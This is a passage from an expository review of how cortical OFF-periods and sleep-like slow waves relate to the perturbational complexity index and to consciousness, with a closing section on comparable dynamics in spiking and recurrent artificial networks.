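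The simulations do not include a thalamus, and their main measure is the time each region spontaneously spends in the down-state. They show that the proposed mechanisms are sufficient to produce slow waves around a lesion, but not which of them operates in a given patient. The mechanism may also change with time. Russo and colleagues suggest that inflammation contributes soon after an injury, while an altered balance between excitation and inhibition may be more important later.

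### Surgically isolated hemispheres

Hemispherotomy is an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons disconnect a large part of the cortex, sometimes a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain. The disconnected tissue stays alive in the skull, but it receives no signals from the senses and cannot control movement. The patient is awake and can speak or act using the other hemisphere. If the isolated part had experiences, it could not report them.

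*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) describes EEG recordings from ten children before and after this operation. The recordings were 20 months apart on average, according to Scientific American. After surgery, the isolated cortex produced large slow waves below 2 Hz while the children were awake.

The study's preprint, *Hemispherotomy*, also reports the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply EEG power declines from low to high frequencies. The exponent is lower in deep sleep than in wakefulness because power is more concentrated at low frequencies. In the isolated cortex, it matched that of children in deep NREM sleep, while in the connected hemisphere it matched wakefulness. The isolated cortex had no sleep spindles, as expected, because it no longer received subcortical input.

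The slow waves can occur while the rest of the brain is awake, and they can persist much longer than the evoked slow waves in Tscherpel's stroke patients, which disappeared within months. A likely reason is that a stroke leaves some pathways through which the cortex can recover its input, whereas a hemispherotomy cuts them permanently.

Whether the isolated cortex is conscious remains uncertain. Slow waves usually indicate a low level of consciousness, but they also occur in some conscious people, such as those who have taken atropine. Colombo and colleagues analyzed background EEG, which does not show how the isolated cortex would respond to a TMS pulse. Applying TMS could test whether the pulse evokes an OFF-period and a simple response. Even a low PCI would be indirect evidence, because researchers have validated the index only in people whose brains were still connected and who could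 report their experience.

### Local and widespread silence

A silent area may have little effect on the rest of the brain if other areas remain active and restore the timing of the response. Pigorini and colleagues suggested that this happens in wakefulness when a strong stimulus silences the cortex near it. If areas throughout the cortex fall silent after receiving input, none of them can restore the timing.

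Widespread OFF-periods also make different cortical areas respond alike. In a healthy waking brain, each area tends to respond to a pulse with a characteristic frequency. Rosanova and colleagues found the same slow wave in their patients' frontal and parietal cortex, so these differences had disappeared. A single bistable area would lower complexity much less, because the other areas could still produce distinct patterns.

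No one knows how much of the cortex must be affected before a person loses consciousness. The children with an isolated hemisphere remained conscious despite slow waves in up to half of their cortex. But surgeons had cut the connections through which the waves could have spread, so the same amount of sleep-like activity might be more disruptive in a connected brain. Location could also matter, since some areas may contribute more to consciousness than others.

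The patient data do not yet show whether a patient's condition depends on how far OFF-periods extend across the cortex. Rosanova and colleagues stimulated both frontal and parietal cortex in only half of their patients, so they could not map this extent in each person. A better test would be to stimulate many sites in unresponsive, minimally conscious and fully conscious patients with similar amounts of damage. If extent is the deciding factor, the share of sites with OFF-periods should predict a patient's condition better than lesion size does.

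Until then, one measurement near an injury is a poor guide to a patient's level of consciousness. The low values in Tscherpel's conscious patients came from the motor cortex of the injured hemisphere. Stimulating the other hemisphere, or an area farther from the damage, might well have evoked a complex response.

### Reversing the silence

If OFF-periods contribute to a patient's condition, some of the lost function might be recoverable without repairing the structural damage. Cortical responses become complex again when a sleeping person wakes up, and D'Andola and colleagues increased complexity in cortical slices with norepinephrine and carbachol. Gaglioti and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Massimini's group for the view that slow waves may cause many of an injury's effects on distant areas. The expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes a perspective in which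 sleep-like activity is the key mechanism behind the network and behavioral consequences of focal injuries. Studies of stroke patients don't yet support that stronger claim, because they mainly show that sleep-like activity and symptoms often improve together.

Several existing treatments might work by reducing OFF-periods. Rosanova and colleagues name the drugs zolpidem and amantadine, electrical or ultrasonic stimulation of the thalamus, weak currents applied through the scalp, and vagus nerve stimulation. Each has improved the behavior of individual patients, but its effect on OFF-periods was unclear. Sarasso's 12 stroke patients recovered during ordinary rehabilitation, which did not target OFF-periods, so their improvement does not show that removing OFF-periods restores function.

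It is also unclear when such a treatment should begin. Slow waves may save energy after an injury, and animal studies have linked low-frequency activity to the growth of new connections. Russo and colleagues suggest that the waves could be protective at first and harmful if they persist. In Tscherpel's study, patients with slow waves in the first two weeks recovered less movement than equally impaired patients without them. The waves may hinder recovery even early on, or they may indicate damage to pathways needed for recovery. In the second case, suppressing the waves would not help and could interfere with repair.

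Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by randomly assigning similar patients to a treatment or a sham and measuring their responses to TMS before and after. They would need to measure slow waves, high-frequency suppression, phase-locking and complexity separately, since these do not always change together. If the treatment abolished OFF-periods and complexity rose soon afterwards, before new connections could form, the OFF-periods would be a likely cause of the earlier low complexity. If complexity stayed low even without OFF-periods, the lost connections would be a better explanation.

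## Which dynamical property the index detects

PCI is high when a pulse has reproducible effects that differ between cortical areas and change over time. That follows from how researchers calculate it. But several properties of the cortex could produce such a response:

- Absence of silence: neurons keep firing after the pulse.
- Weak adaptation: firing does little to make neurons less excitable.
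- Lasting, reproducible effects: the pulse controls the timing of activity for a long time.
- Reliable and specific effects: the same input always has the same outcome, and different inputs have different outcomes.
- Integration together with differentiation: areas influence one another without all doing the same thing.

These properties tend to change together between wakefulness and deep sleep, so comparing the two states cannot show which one the index detects. Unusual cases in which one property changes without the others are more informative.

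### Effective information in a four-state system

Effective information measures how reliable and specific a system's effects are. According to *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced it to go beyond statistical dependence by perturbing a system at random. The experimenter sets the system to each of its $n$ states equally often and asks how much the next state reveals about the one chosen:

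$$EI=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i).$$

Here, $p_i$ is the probability distribution of the next state when the system starts in state $i$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 when the outcome is certain to $\log_2 n$ when all $n$ states are equally likely.

A system with four states, A to D, could follow any of these rules:

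| Rule | $H(\bar p)$ | Average $H(p_i)$ | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state leads to its own successor | 2 | 0 | 2 bits |
| A and B lead to A, C and D lead to C | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| All four states lead to A | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Each state leads to a random state | 2 | 2 | 0 bits |

If each state has its own successor, the next state determines the starting state exactly. If pairs of states share a successor, it determines only the pair. It gives no information about the starting state if all states lead to A, because the outcome is always the same, or if the successor is random, because the outcome does not depend on where the system started.

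Determinism is low when one state can have many successors, and degeneracy is high when many states share a successor. Both range from 0 to 1. Effective information equals $\log_2 n \times (\text{determinism} - \text{degeneracy})$, and *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) calls the difference in parentheses effectiveness. Effectiveness reaches 1 only if every state has exactly one successor and no two states share one, which *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) describes as a permutation matrix.

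Setting all states equally often matters because a system may not visit all of them by itself. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) contrasts effective information with ordinary mutual information between past and future, which depends on the states that occur. If each of the four states leads back to itself, the system never leaves its starting state. Watching it would reveal nothing about the other three states, but its effective information is still 2 bits.

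High effective information does not require integration, though. The four states could be the on/off combinations of two neurons that each keep their own state. The system has 2 bits of effective information, yet neither neuron affects the other. PCI would be low in a large system of this kind, because a pulse to one part would never reach the rest.

### How an OFF-period could erase an input

Pigorini and colleagues argue that cortical bistability reduces effective information in two steps. Different inputs all push the neurons into the same silent state, which increases degeneracy. Firing then restarts at random times, so the same input can have different outcomes, which reduces determinism.

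In the four-state system, this would mean that every state leads to A, the silent state, and that A then leads to a random state. Once the system reaches A, no later step can recover the starting state, because everything that follows depends only on A. The convergence alone therefore erases the difference between inputs, and the random restart is needed to explain why phase-locking ends.

If the same varied sequence of activity followed every silence, a system's response would remain phase-locked and could be complex, but it would not depend on the input. PCI could still be high, because each value comes from pulses to a single site and does not compare the effects of different inputs.

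Even occasional OFF-periods can erase much of the effective information. Suppose each state normally leads to its own successor, but an OFF-period sometimes leaves the system in any of the four states with equal probability. If this happens a quarter of the time, effective information falls from 2 bits to about 1. If it happens half the time, only 0.45 bits remain.

Pigorini's recordings support the loss of determinism more directly than they support convergence. Phase-locking tests determinism by comparing responses to repetitions of the same pulse. Testing for convergence requires comparing responses to different inputs, but the researchers analyzed only one stimulation site per patient. They inferred convergence from the stereotyped shape of the response.

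The clinicians stimulated several sites in each patient, in up to 20 sessions, so similar recordings could provide a better test. One could train a computer program to identify the stimulated site from the response. If OFF-periods erase the input, the program should do no better than chance on activity recorded after the silence in sleep, but should still identify the site from activity in the same time window during wakefulness.

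The result would also depend on how finely the researchers describe the activity. Suppose a system has four states, where A, B and C each lead to A, B or C at random, and D leads back to itself. Its effective information is 0.81 bits. Treating A, B and C as a single state raises this to 1 bit, because the coarser description leaves out the randomness. Similarly, a pulse in sleep has a fairly reliable effect on whether the cortex is active or silent, but not on the phase of its fast activity.

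### Cases that separate the candidates

Four cases help to distinguish between silence, adaptation and lasting phase-locking. For each case, the last three columns give the complexity expected if silence, adaptation or phase-locking alone determined it.

| Case | Actual complexity | Expected from silence | Expected from adaptation | Expected from phase-locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence without lost phase-locking (awake rats) | High | Reduced | High | High |
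| Silence with intermediate complexity (rats under ketamine) | Intermediate | Low | Unclear | Fairly high |
| Low complexity without marked slow oscillations (slices with kainate) | Low | Fairly high | Low | Raised |
| Missing tissue or connections | Low, in theory | High | High | Depends on the remaining tissue |

Silence is the weakest candidate for the property the index detects. Awake rats had complex responses even though the pulses often silenced their cortex, and in Pigorini's awake patients, phase-locking outlasted the silence at a few contacts.

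Anesthetized mice also show silence with intermediate complexity. Destexhe and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dasilva's group recorded from 32 electrodes on the cortical surface at three depths of anesthesia. A slow oscillation was present at all three depths, but the response to stimulation became less complex as anesthesia deepened. The difference across the three depths was significant (P = 0.0046), although in pairwise tests only the deepest and lightest differed clearly. The presence of OFF-periods therefore does not by itself determine complexity, but their length or extent still could, since these may also change with depth.

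A response must be varied as well as reproducible to have high complexity. The strongest evidence that lasting phase-locking is not enough comes from slices of visual cortex, where kainate doubled it but complexity hardly rose. The slow wave in sleep also supports this, since it reliably follows each pulse for hundreds of milliseconds but adds little complexity.

Sarasso and colleagues explain the kainate result by treating bistability as a latent property, meaning that neurons may be prone to silence even if the activity before the pulse contains no slow waves. This is plausible because a pulse can reveal OFF-periods that rarely occur spontaneously. But if any case of low complexity could count as evidence of a latent tendency, no result could contradict the hypothesis. The tendency should at least be visible after the pulse, yet the evoked silence in the kainate slices was brief.

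Slow waves can also occur without low complexity, for example in children with Angelman syndrome and in healthy people who have taken tiagabine, so PCI does not simply measure how large the slow waves are. Sarasso and colleagues suggest that in these cases a few strong local sources may dominate the scalp EEG while the rest of the cortex works much as it does in wakefulness.

The claim that missing connections lower complexity rests mainly on theory. In 1998, Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed that consciousness requires a particular arrangement of connections between the cortex and the thalamus. Their hypothesis predicted that damage to these connections would lower complexity. Severely injured patients often have both damaged connections and OFF-periods, so their low values do not show whether the damage lowers complexity on its own.

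The cerebellum could provide a test that doesn't require an injury. It has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, but they form small modules that work largely independently and do not pass excitation back and forth. Sarasso and colleagues expect that a pulse to one module would have little effect on the others. Complexity would be low because of the wiring, even without silence or strong adaptation. Researchers have not yet confirmed this by stimulating the cerebellum.

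None of these four cases tests whether effects are specific to their inputs, because the comparisons were between brain states, drugs or structures. All four are consistent with the index detecting integration together with differentiation, but this is only modest support, because Casali and colleagues designed PCI to be high when both are present.

A high PCI does not guarantee full integration. A pulse could set off different responses in ten areas that do not influence one another. The averaged response would be reproducible and varied, even though influence ran only outward from the stimulated site. Stimulating each of the ten areas in turn would reveal the lack of influence between them. PCI is therefore best understood as a measure of how varied a pulse's reproducible effects are, which is evidence of integration and differentiation but not a complete measure of either.

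### Switching between states in a whole-brain model

Silence lowers complexity when many areas fall silent together. If they switched between activity and silence in different combinations, they could produce many more patterns. Eight areas that always switch together have two joint states, while eight that can switch separately have 256.

Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, studied a model of the whole brain in which each region switches between an up-state and a down-state. It has 84 cortical and subcortical regions, and the connections between them come from a brain scan of one healthy person. Two equations describe each region:

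$$\frac{dr}{dt}=\frac{\Delta}{\pi}+2rv,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=v^2+\bar\eta+Jr+I(t)-(\pi r)^2.$$

The variables $r$ and $v$ are the region's average firing rate and membrane voltage. The parameter $\bar\eta$ is the typical excitability of its neurons, $\Delta$ is how much that excitability varies between them, and $J$ is the strength of their connections. The input $I(t)$ depends on how much connected regions fired a short time earlier, scaled by a global coupling strength $G$.

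With $\Delta=1$, $J=15$, $\bar\eta=-5$ and no input, a region has two stable equilibria, at firing rates of about 0.08 and 1.03 in the model's units. Each region is therefore bistable in the mathematical sense, and noise makes it switch between the two equilibria. The model has no adaptation.

When coupling was weak, the regions switched mostly independently, or stayed silent most of the time if there was little noise. When coupling was strong, most regions remained active in a stable pattern. At intermediate strengths, groups of regions became active together in cascades of varying size and duration.

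The researchers then stimulated one region at a time and measured the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the whole network over the next 10 seconds. They divided it by the complexity of an otherwise identical simulation with the same noise but no pulse. With $G$ at about 0.55, in the intermediate range, a pulse could increase complexity up to fivefold. Far from this value, pulses made little difference. Pulses could also reduce complexity, most strongly in the same intermediate range, so a pulse could either trigger a cascade or interrupt one.

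Switching between activity and silence can therefore increase complexity in a model if the regions switch in varied combinations, but the size of the increase is less certain. Breyton and colleagues reported the highest value they found for each parameter setting. They ran 2,380 trials per setting near the peak (140 for each of 17 stimulated regions) and 102 per setting elsewhere (six for each region). The highest of 2,380 values will usually exceed the highest of 102 even if nothing else differs, so the peak is probably exaggerated. But the pulse-free simulations do not have this problem, and their cascades were most prominent at about the same coupling strength.

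The simulated index also differs from PCI. Breyton and colleagues acknowledge that 10 seconds is far longer than the response measured in people, although they argue that the model has no fixed timescale. They also did not average the response over trials, so a pulse that triggered a different cascade each time could raise their index. PCI is computed from an averaged response, which would exclude most of this activity. The model therefore shows that switching can make activity more varied after a pulse, but not that it makes the reproducible response more varied.

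Other whole-brain models include adaptation. Destexhe and colleagues describe simulations in which stronger adaptation replaced irregular activity with slow oscillations and lowered PCI. This does not contradict Breyton's result, because the simulated regions became more synchronized instead of switching in many combinations.

Breyton and colleagues also looked for signs of the intermediate regime in the spontaneous EEG of 15 volunteers, five each for propofol, xenon and ketamine anesthesia. They measured "fluidity", which is high when the pattern of correlations between electrodes keeps changing and earlier patterns return. Across the group, fluidity separated wakefulness and ketamine from propofol and xenon without error, as PCI did. The number of distinct activity patterns was lower under anesthesia than in wakefulness in every volunteer, including those given ketamine, who reported dreams.

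The variety of spontaneous activity therefore depends on how one measures it and does not always match the variety of the evoked response. Similarly, in Dasilva's mice, the depth of anesthesia affected the complexity of evoked activity but had no significant effect on that of spontaneous activity (P = 0.19).

### Whether OFF-periods are sufficient or necessary

A brief or local OFF-period is not sufficient for low complexity. Awake animals can produce a complex response despite a short silence, and conscious stroke patients can have OFF-periods near their injury while the opposite hemisphere responds normally. A silence is probably sufficient if it affects most of the responding areas and firing restarts at random times afterward, although the index's exact value would still depend on how varied the response was before the silence.

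OFF-periods are probably not necessary for low complexity either. Missing connections should lower complexity without them. In a model of a cortical slice, very strong inhibition did so by keeping activity from spreading. In mice under isoflurane, the evoked response was shorter than in wakefulness, even though the distinct silent period had disappeared.

Sarasso and colleagues describe another possible cause of low complexity, which involves the large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex. Branches near the top of these cells receive feedback from other cortical areas and the thalamus, while branches near the cell body mainly receive signals from areas earlier in the processing hierarchy. In rodents, several anesthetics disconnect the upper branches from the rest of the cell. The neurons could then keep firing without responding to feedback, so cortical areas would no longer influence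 each other in both directions. Researchers have not yet shown that this lowers complexity across the whole brain, or that it happens in sleep and coma. It could also occur alongside OFF-periods.

OFF-periods are therefore best described as one common cause of low complexity, so a low PCI alone does not show that the cortex fell silent. They follow pulses in NREM sleep, under several anesthetics and in unresponsive patients with low PCI, and drugs that reduce the cortex's tendency to fall silent can raise complexity. But no experiment has prevented the silence while leaving everything else unchanged, so it is unknown how much of the low complexity the silence causes.

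### From complexity to consciousness

PCI distinguishes well between conditions in which people report experiences and those in which they do not, but this does not show that consciousness depends on the property PCI measures. Complexity could be a side effect of whatever makes people conscious, much as a fever accompanies an infection without causing it. Pigorini and colleagues similarly caution, in discussing OFF-periods, that bistability does not directly index the level of consciousness.

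Those who link complexity to consciousness start from the properties of experience. Tononi and Edelman argued that each experience is unified, because a person perceives a scene as a whole, and specific, because it differs from a vast number of other possible experiences. They concluded that the neural process behind an experience must be integrated and differentiated.

This conclusion also requires assuming that the neural process shares these features with the experience. A critic could reject that assumption, since a representation doesn't generally need to share the features of what it represents, just as the word "red" doesn't need to be printed in red ink.

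Sarasso and colleagues reply with evidence as well as theory. The 1998 hypothesis predicted low complexity in NREM sleep, general anesthesia and generalized seizures but high complexity in REM sleep, long before researchers could test this properly. Later results matched these predictions.

A review found 182 studies that applied complexity-related measures to consciousness. According to the review, every study that compared conscious with unconscious states found higher complexity in the conscious state. The researchers came from several groups with different theories, so the result does not depend on one laboratory. Other proposed markers of consciousness have done less well. For example, synchronized gamma activity can persist or increase during seizures in which people lose consciousness.

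The number makes the agreement look more decisive than it is. Only 23 of the studies stimulated the cortex directly, while the other 159 analyzed activity without such stimulation. The two approaches can give different results. For example, when people close their eyes, the complexity of their ongoing activity tends to fall, but PCI stays the same. Studies that found no difference may also have been less likely to be published. Several people who helped develop PCI also co-wrote the review.

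Other theories besides Tononi's can also explain why widespread neuronal silence would accompany unconsciousness. Pigorini and colleagues point to evidence that conscious perception requires neuronal activity to remain stable for hundreds of milliseconds. Other theories emphasize recurrent processing, in which brain areas repeatedly exchange signals. An OFF-period that begins 100 milliseconds after an input could disrupt both the stable activity and the exchange of signals. The PCI results do not show which explanation is right.

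A separate objection is that integration and differentiation may not be enough for consciousness. Sarasso and colleagues discuss a debate involving the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about networks that are simple to build but have high integrated information, the quantity that Tononi's later theory identifies with consciousness. If the theory is right, some regular grids of simple elements would be conscious, which many people find absurd.

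Sarasso and colleagues reply that parts of the human cortex, particularly towards the back of the brain, also have grid-like connections. They propose testing whether these circuits produce especially high complexity and whether people need them in order to be conscious or to experience space. Positive results would make the theory's claim about grids less strange, but would not show that a grid is conscious on its own, because the circuits tested would still be part of a human brain.

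## Counterparts in spiking and recurrent artificial networks

Artificial neural networks consist of simple computing units joined by connections, whose strengths (weights) change during training. Some of these networks have the ingredients of cortical bistability, including recurrent connections and adaptation, which Sanchez-Vives and colleagues name as the minimum a network needs for slow oscillations. In some of them, however, adaptation preserves information about an input instead of erasing it. Others alternate between firing and silence, but researchers have mainly used them to study learning, not the response to a pulse.

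### What would count as a counterpart

A network can fall silent for many reasons, such as a lack of input or broken connections. A counterpart to cortical bistability would need four features:

- Intact connections: the units stay connected and respond strongly to a pulse at first.
- Self-suppression: the activity that the pulse triggers causes the silence that follows.
- Loss of the trace: once activity resumes, it no longer depends on the pulse.
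- A global switch: one setting turns this behavior on and off throughout the network while the weights stay the same.

The switch corresponds to the fall in acetylcholine and norepinephrine at the onset of sleep.

The two connected networks that Cattani and colleagues simulated have all four features, and the strength of adaptation determines whether they appear. These networks imitate the cortex but do not perform a task. It is less clear whether networks that do perform tasks can behave the same way.

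Competition between units can look similar. In many networks, the units that respond most strongly to an input inhibit the rest. Most of the network then falls silent, but the units that remain active still encode the input.

### Adaptive neurons as a memory

The units of a spiking network communicate through brief, all-or-none pulses, as neurons do. Bellec, Salaj and colleagues (2018), in *Long short-term memory and learning-to-learn in networks of spiking neurons*, gave some of these units adaptation. Each spike raises the neuron's firing threshold, which then gradually returns to its baseline:

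$$B(t)=b^0+\beta\,b(t),\qquad b(t+\delta t)=\rho\,b(t)+(1-\rho)\,z(t),\qquad \rho=e^{-\delta t/\tau_a}.$$

Here, $B$ is the threshold, $b^0$ is its baseline, $z$ represents the neuron's spikes, and $\delta t$ is the 1-millisecond time step. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of adaptation, and $\tau_a$ sets how long it lasts.

In one test, the network received an image of a handwritten digit one pixel at a time, over 784 milliseconds, and had to classify the digit at the end. With $\tau_a$ at 700 milliseconds, about a third of the threshold increase from a spike at the first pixel remained at the last. The network had 120 ordinary and 100 adapting neurons and classified 94.7% of the digits correctly. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network without spikes, reached 98.5%. In a speech recognition task, replacing the adapting neurons with ordinary ones raised the error rate from 33.2% to 37%.

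The thresholds can also hold what a network has learned from a few examples. After long training on many related mathematical functions, a network with its weights fixed could usually approximate a new function from 5 to 20 examples. Since the weights did not change, the information about the new function had to be in the network's current activity and thresholds.

These networks therefore suppress their own activity without losing the trace. A neuron that has fired a lot becomes less likely to fire again, and this reduced firing carries the information. Bellec and colleagues describe this as storing information "through non-firing of neurons".

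The network differs from sleeping cortex partly because thresholds rise only in the neurons that fired, so different inputs leave different patterns of thresholds. The remaining neurons can keep firing, and training adjusts the weights so that the network can use the pattern. But during an OFF-period, most neurons in a cortical area fall silent together. The sleeping cortex could still hold some trace of the input, because the neurons that fired most should also be the most fatigued, but measurements of phase-locking would not reveal it.

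Raising $\beta$ in all adapting neurons is an obvious candidate for the global switch. With strong enough adaptation, the same network might fall silent after a pulse and lose information about the input. Bellec and colleagues tested their networks on tasks and did not look for this transition.

### Networks with a sleep-like phase

Other researchers have deliberately made artificial networks alternate between firing and silence. In *Sleep-like slow oscillations improve visual classification through synaptic homeostasis and memory association*, Capone, Pastorelli and colleagues (2019) built a spiking network with a simplified cortex and thalamus and trained it on three images of each handwritten digit. A separate group of 20 cortical neurons came to represent each image.

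To simulate sleep, they strengthened adaptation and reduced the weights from inhibitory to excitatory cortical neurons to an eighth of their waking value. They also gave the cortex random input and the thalamus none. The network then produced up-states of a few hundred milliseconds, separated by silence. Its weights could change throughout, under a rule that strengthens or weakens a connection depending on which of the two neurons fires first.

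After 3,000 seconds of this sleep, the network classified 64% of new images correctly, compared with 58% before. Capone and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to interactions between cortex and thalamus. When a group of neurons entered an up-state, it reactivated a thalamic pattern like the one it had learned. This pattern activated groups that represented similar images, and the connections between these groups became stronger. Without the connections from cortex to thalamus, the improvement was significantly smaller.

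The up-states thus reflected earlier learning even though silence separated them. This is compatible with the idea that silence erases an input, because the trace of a recent pulse is in the ongoing activity, while the network's long-term memories are in its weights, which survive the silence. Similarly, a sleeping person does not lose old memories each time the cortex falls silent.

The sleep phase differs from wakefulness in adaptation, inhibition and the changing weights, so no single global change separates the two. As a control, Capone and colleagues kept adaptation and inhibition at their waking values. The network then fired irregularly and its weights did not change significantly. The altered settings were therefore necessary for the effects of sleep, but the control does not show whether stronger adaptation alone would have been enough.

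Later work extended the model. In 2021, Bruno Golosio's group used it for repeated cycles of learning and sleep. *NREM and REM* (2022) describes a version with two cortical areas and an added phase that imitates REM sleep. In *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency*, Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues (2026) also let the connections between cortex and thalamus change during sleep.

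| Images | Connections that change during sleep | Accuracy before sleep | Accuracy after 2,000 s of sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Within the cortex | 59.7% | 66.2% |
| Handwritten digits | Within the cortex and to and from the thalamus | 59.7% | 69.6% |
| Color photographs | Within the cortex | 60.4% | 64.6% |
| Color photographs | Within the cortex and to and from the thalamus | 60.4% | 65.9% |

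The version in which all these connections could change also needed less energy after sleep. Tonielli and colleagues estimate a reduction of about 18% for the digit task, compared with 10% when only connections within the cortex changed.

The network was woken after every 100 seconds of sleep by restoring all the waking settings, then put back to sleep after a test. The settings can therefore switch the network between the two states repeatedly. But silent periods during sleep also lengthened from about 0.2 seconds at the beginning to about 1.1 seconds at the end, under the same sleep settings, because the connections had become weaker overall. A test of whether a setting causes the silence would therefore have to keep the connection weights fixed.

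A sleep-like phase does not always involve silence. Tonielli and colleagues describe a 2022 model by Ryan Golden's group in which random input makes a spiking network replay earlier learning, which keeps it from forgetting one task while it learns another. The researchers chose the input to keep the average firing rate close to the rate during training. This phase imitates REM sleep and is not a candidate counterpart to the OFF-period.

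### Stimulating the networks

Neither Capone's nor Tonielli's protocol tests how the sleeping network responds to a stimulus. Capone and colleagues gave the thalamus no external input during sleep, and Tonielli and colleagues showed the test images only after restoring the waking settings. Their results therefore show how sleep affects later performance, but not whether a pulse during sleep would cause silence or how long its effects would last.

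Researchers have also studied sleep-like activity on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses. *A Comprehensive Workflow for General-Purpose Neural Modeling* (2010) includes a network with strong adaptation among its test cases for such chips. The network spontaneously alternates between up- and down-states. Reducing adaptation switches the whole network to continuous firing, similar to waking activity.

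*A neuronal dynamics study on a neuromorphic chip* (2017) comes closer to the test with a pulse, reporting the activity of a chip that received external stimuli 25 milliseconds apart on average. In a state the researchers called "coma-like", neurons rarely fired and their activity did not spread. The response was weak from the beginning, unlike that of the sleeping cortex. The stimuli also came too close together to show what happens in the few hundred milliseconds after a single pulse.

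Measures related to PCI have been linked to artificial networks more in theory than in experiments. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) proposes perturbing a system and compressing its response to connect PCI with integrated information theory. *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) applies Lempel-Ziv complexity, the measure of compressibility behind PCI, to the output of spiking networks, but uses it to classify that output rather than to measure the response to a perturbation.

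A direct test would be fairly simple in a network like Tonielli's. One could freeze the weights, briefly excite one group of neurons, and repeat this a few hundred times with different random input. Comparing the responses under waking and sleep settings would show whether silence follows the stimulus and whether later activity remains phase-locked to it. Changing adaptation and inhibition separately would show which of them matters.

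The test should also include pulses to different groups of neurons, to check whether a program can identify the stimulated group from later activity, as suggested for the patients with depth electrodes. In a network with a REM-like phase, the same test could show whether the response becomes complex again, as it does in people during REM sleep.

### Memory and fatigue in a single unit

Many recurrent networks use units without spikes, whose activity is a number that the network updates at each step. The simplest such unit receives its own previous activity as input:

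$$h(t+1)=\tanh\bigl(w\,h(t)+\text{input}(t)\bigr).$$

The function tanh keeps the activity $h$ between −1 and 1, and the weight $w$ sets how strongly the unit excites itself. Since tanh never increases the size of a number, a unit with $w=0.5$ loses at least half of its activity at each step without input. If a pulse raises $h$ to 0.8, $h$ falls to 0.38 after one step, 0.19 after two, and less than 0.001 after ten.

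With $w=2$, the unit has two stable states, at about −0.96 and 0.96, which one can think of as silent and active. To leave the silent state, it needs a pulse greater than about 1.92. A pulse of 1.5 raises it only to −0.39, and it then falls back. A pulse of 2.5 raises it to 0.53, and it then climbs to 0.96 and stays there indefinitely, so its state shows that a strong pulse has occurred.

Adding a fatigue variable $a$ can erase this memory:

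$$h(t+1)=\tanh\bigl(2h(t)-g\,a(t)+\text{input}(t)\bigr),$$

$$a(t+1)=0.9\,a(t)+0.1\,\bigl(1+h(t)\bigr).$$

Fatigue approaches 2 if the unit stays fully active and 0 if it stays fully silent. The strength $g$ determines how much fatigue opposes activity. The active state disappears when $g\,a$ exceeds

$$\sqrt2-\operatorname{artanh}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx0.53.$$

If $g$ is 0.25, $g\,a$ is always below 0.5, so the unit can remain active. If $g$ is 1, fatigue passes the limit about four steps after a pulse, and the unit falls silent soon afterwards. The table shows the activity after a single pulse of 3. The unit with $w=0.5$ starts at 0, and the other two start in their silent state.

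| Steps after the pulse | $w=0.5$ | $w=2$ | $w=2$, with fatigue ($g=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.00 | 0.96 | −0.22 |
| 11 | 0.00 | 0.96 | −0.99 |

The first and third units lose the memory in different ways. With $w=0.5$, activity fades. With fatigue, the unit first responds almost as strongly as the one that retains the memory, but its own activity then silences it. The weight is 2 both with and without fatigue, so $g$ determines whether the memory lasts.

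The fatigue variable retains a trace of the pulse for a while. Right after the unit falls silent, a second pulse of 3 cannot make it active for more than a moment. But fatigue loses a tenth of its excess at each step, and the unit eventually reaches the state it would be in without a pulse. A pulse of 4 leads to the same state, so one cannot tell from the final state how strong the pulse was or whether there was one.

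This unit stays silent until the next pulse, whereas cortical neurons start firing again. With a constant input of 1, the unit also restarts, then alternates between activity and silence, with about 23 steps in each. A pulse shifts the timing of this cycle, and without randomness this trace of the pulse could last indefinitely. Small random inputs would make the restart times vary and gradually remove the trace, as in the cortical model of Cattani and colleagues.

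### Bistable recurrent cells

Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, used two stable states to help recurrent networks remember. Their inspiration was neurons that can stay in either of two states after a brief input. This is bistability in the mathematical sense, not the neurophysiologists' "cortical bistability". Each cell follows the rule

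$$h_t=c_t\,h_{t-1}+(1-c_t)\tanh\bigl(Ux_t+a_t\,h_{t-1}\bigr),$$

where $x_t$ is the input and $U$ its weights. The value $a_t$, which here has nothing to do with fatigue, corresponds to $w$ in the simple unit and lies between 0 and 2. Without input, the cell has one stable state if $a_t$ is at most 1 and two if it is greater. The value $c_t$, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the cell changes. The network calculates both values anew at each step.

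In one task, the network received a series of random numbers and had to report the first one at the end. Always guessing zero would give an average squared error of about 1. With series of 600 numbers, two standard recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, did no better. The bistable cells had an error of 0.16, and a version in which cells also influence one another's $a_t$ and $c_t$ had an error of 0.0005. With series of five numbers, the standard networks were slightly more accurate than both bistable versions.

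The advantage comes partly from easier training. In a second task, the standard networks remembered well when the training data included both short and long delays, but failed when all the delays were long. So they could hold information for a long time, but had difficulty learning to do this from long delays alone. Vecoven and colleagues ran each test only three times, but the differences at long delays were very large.

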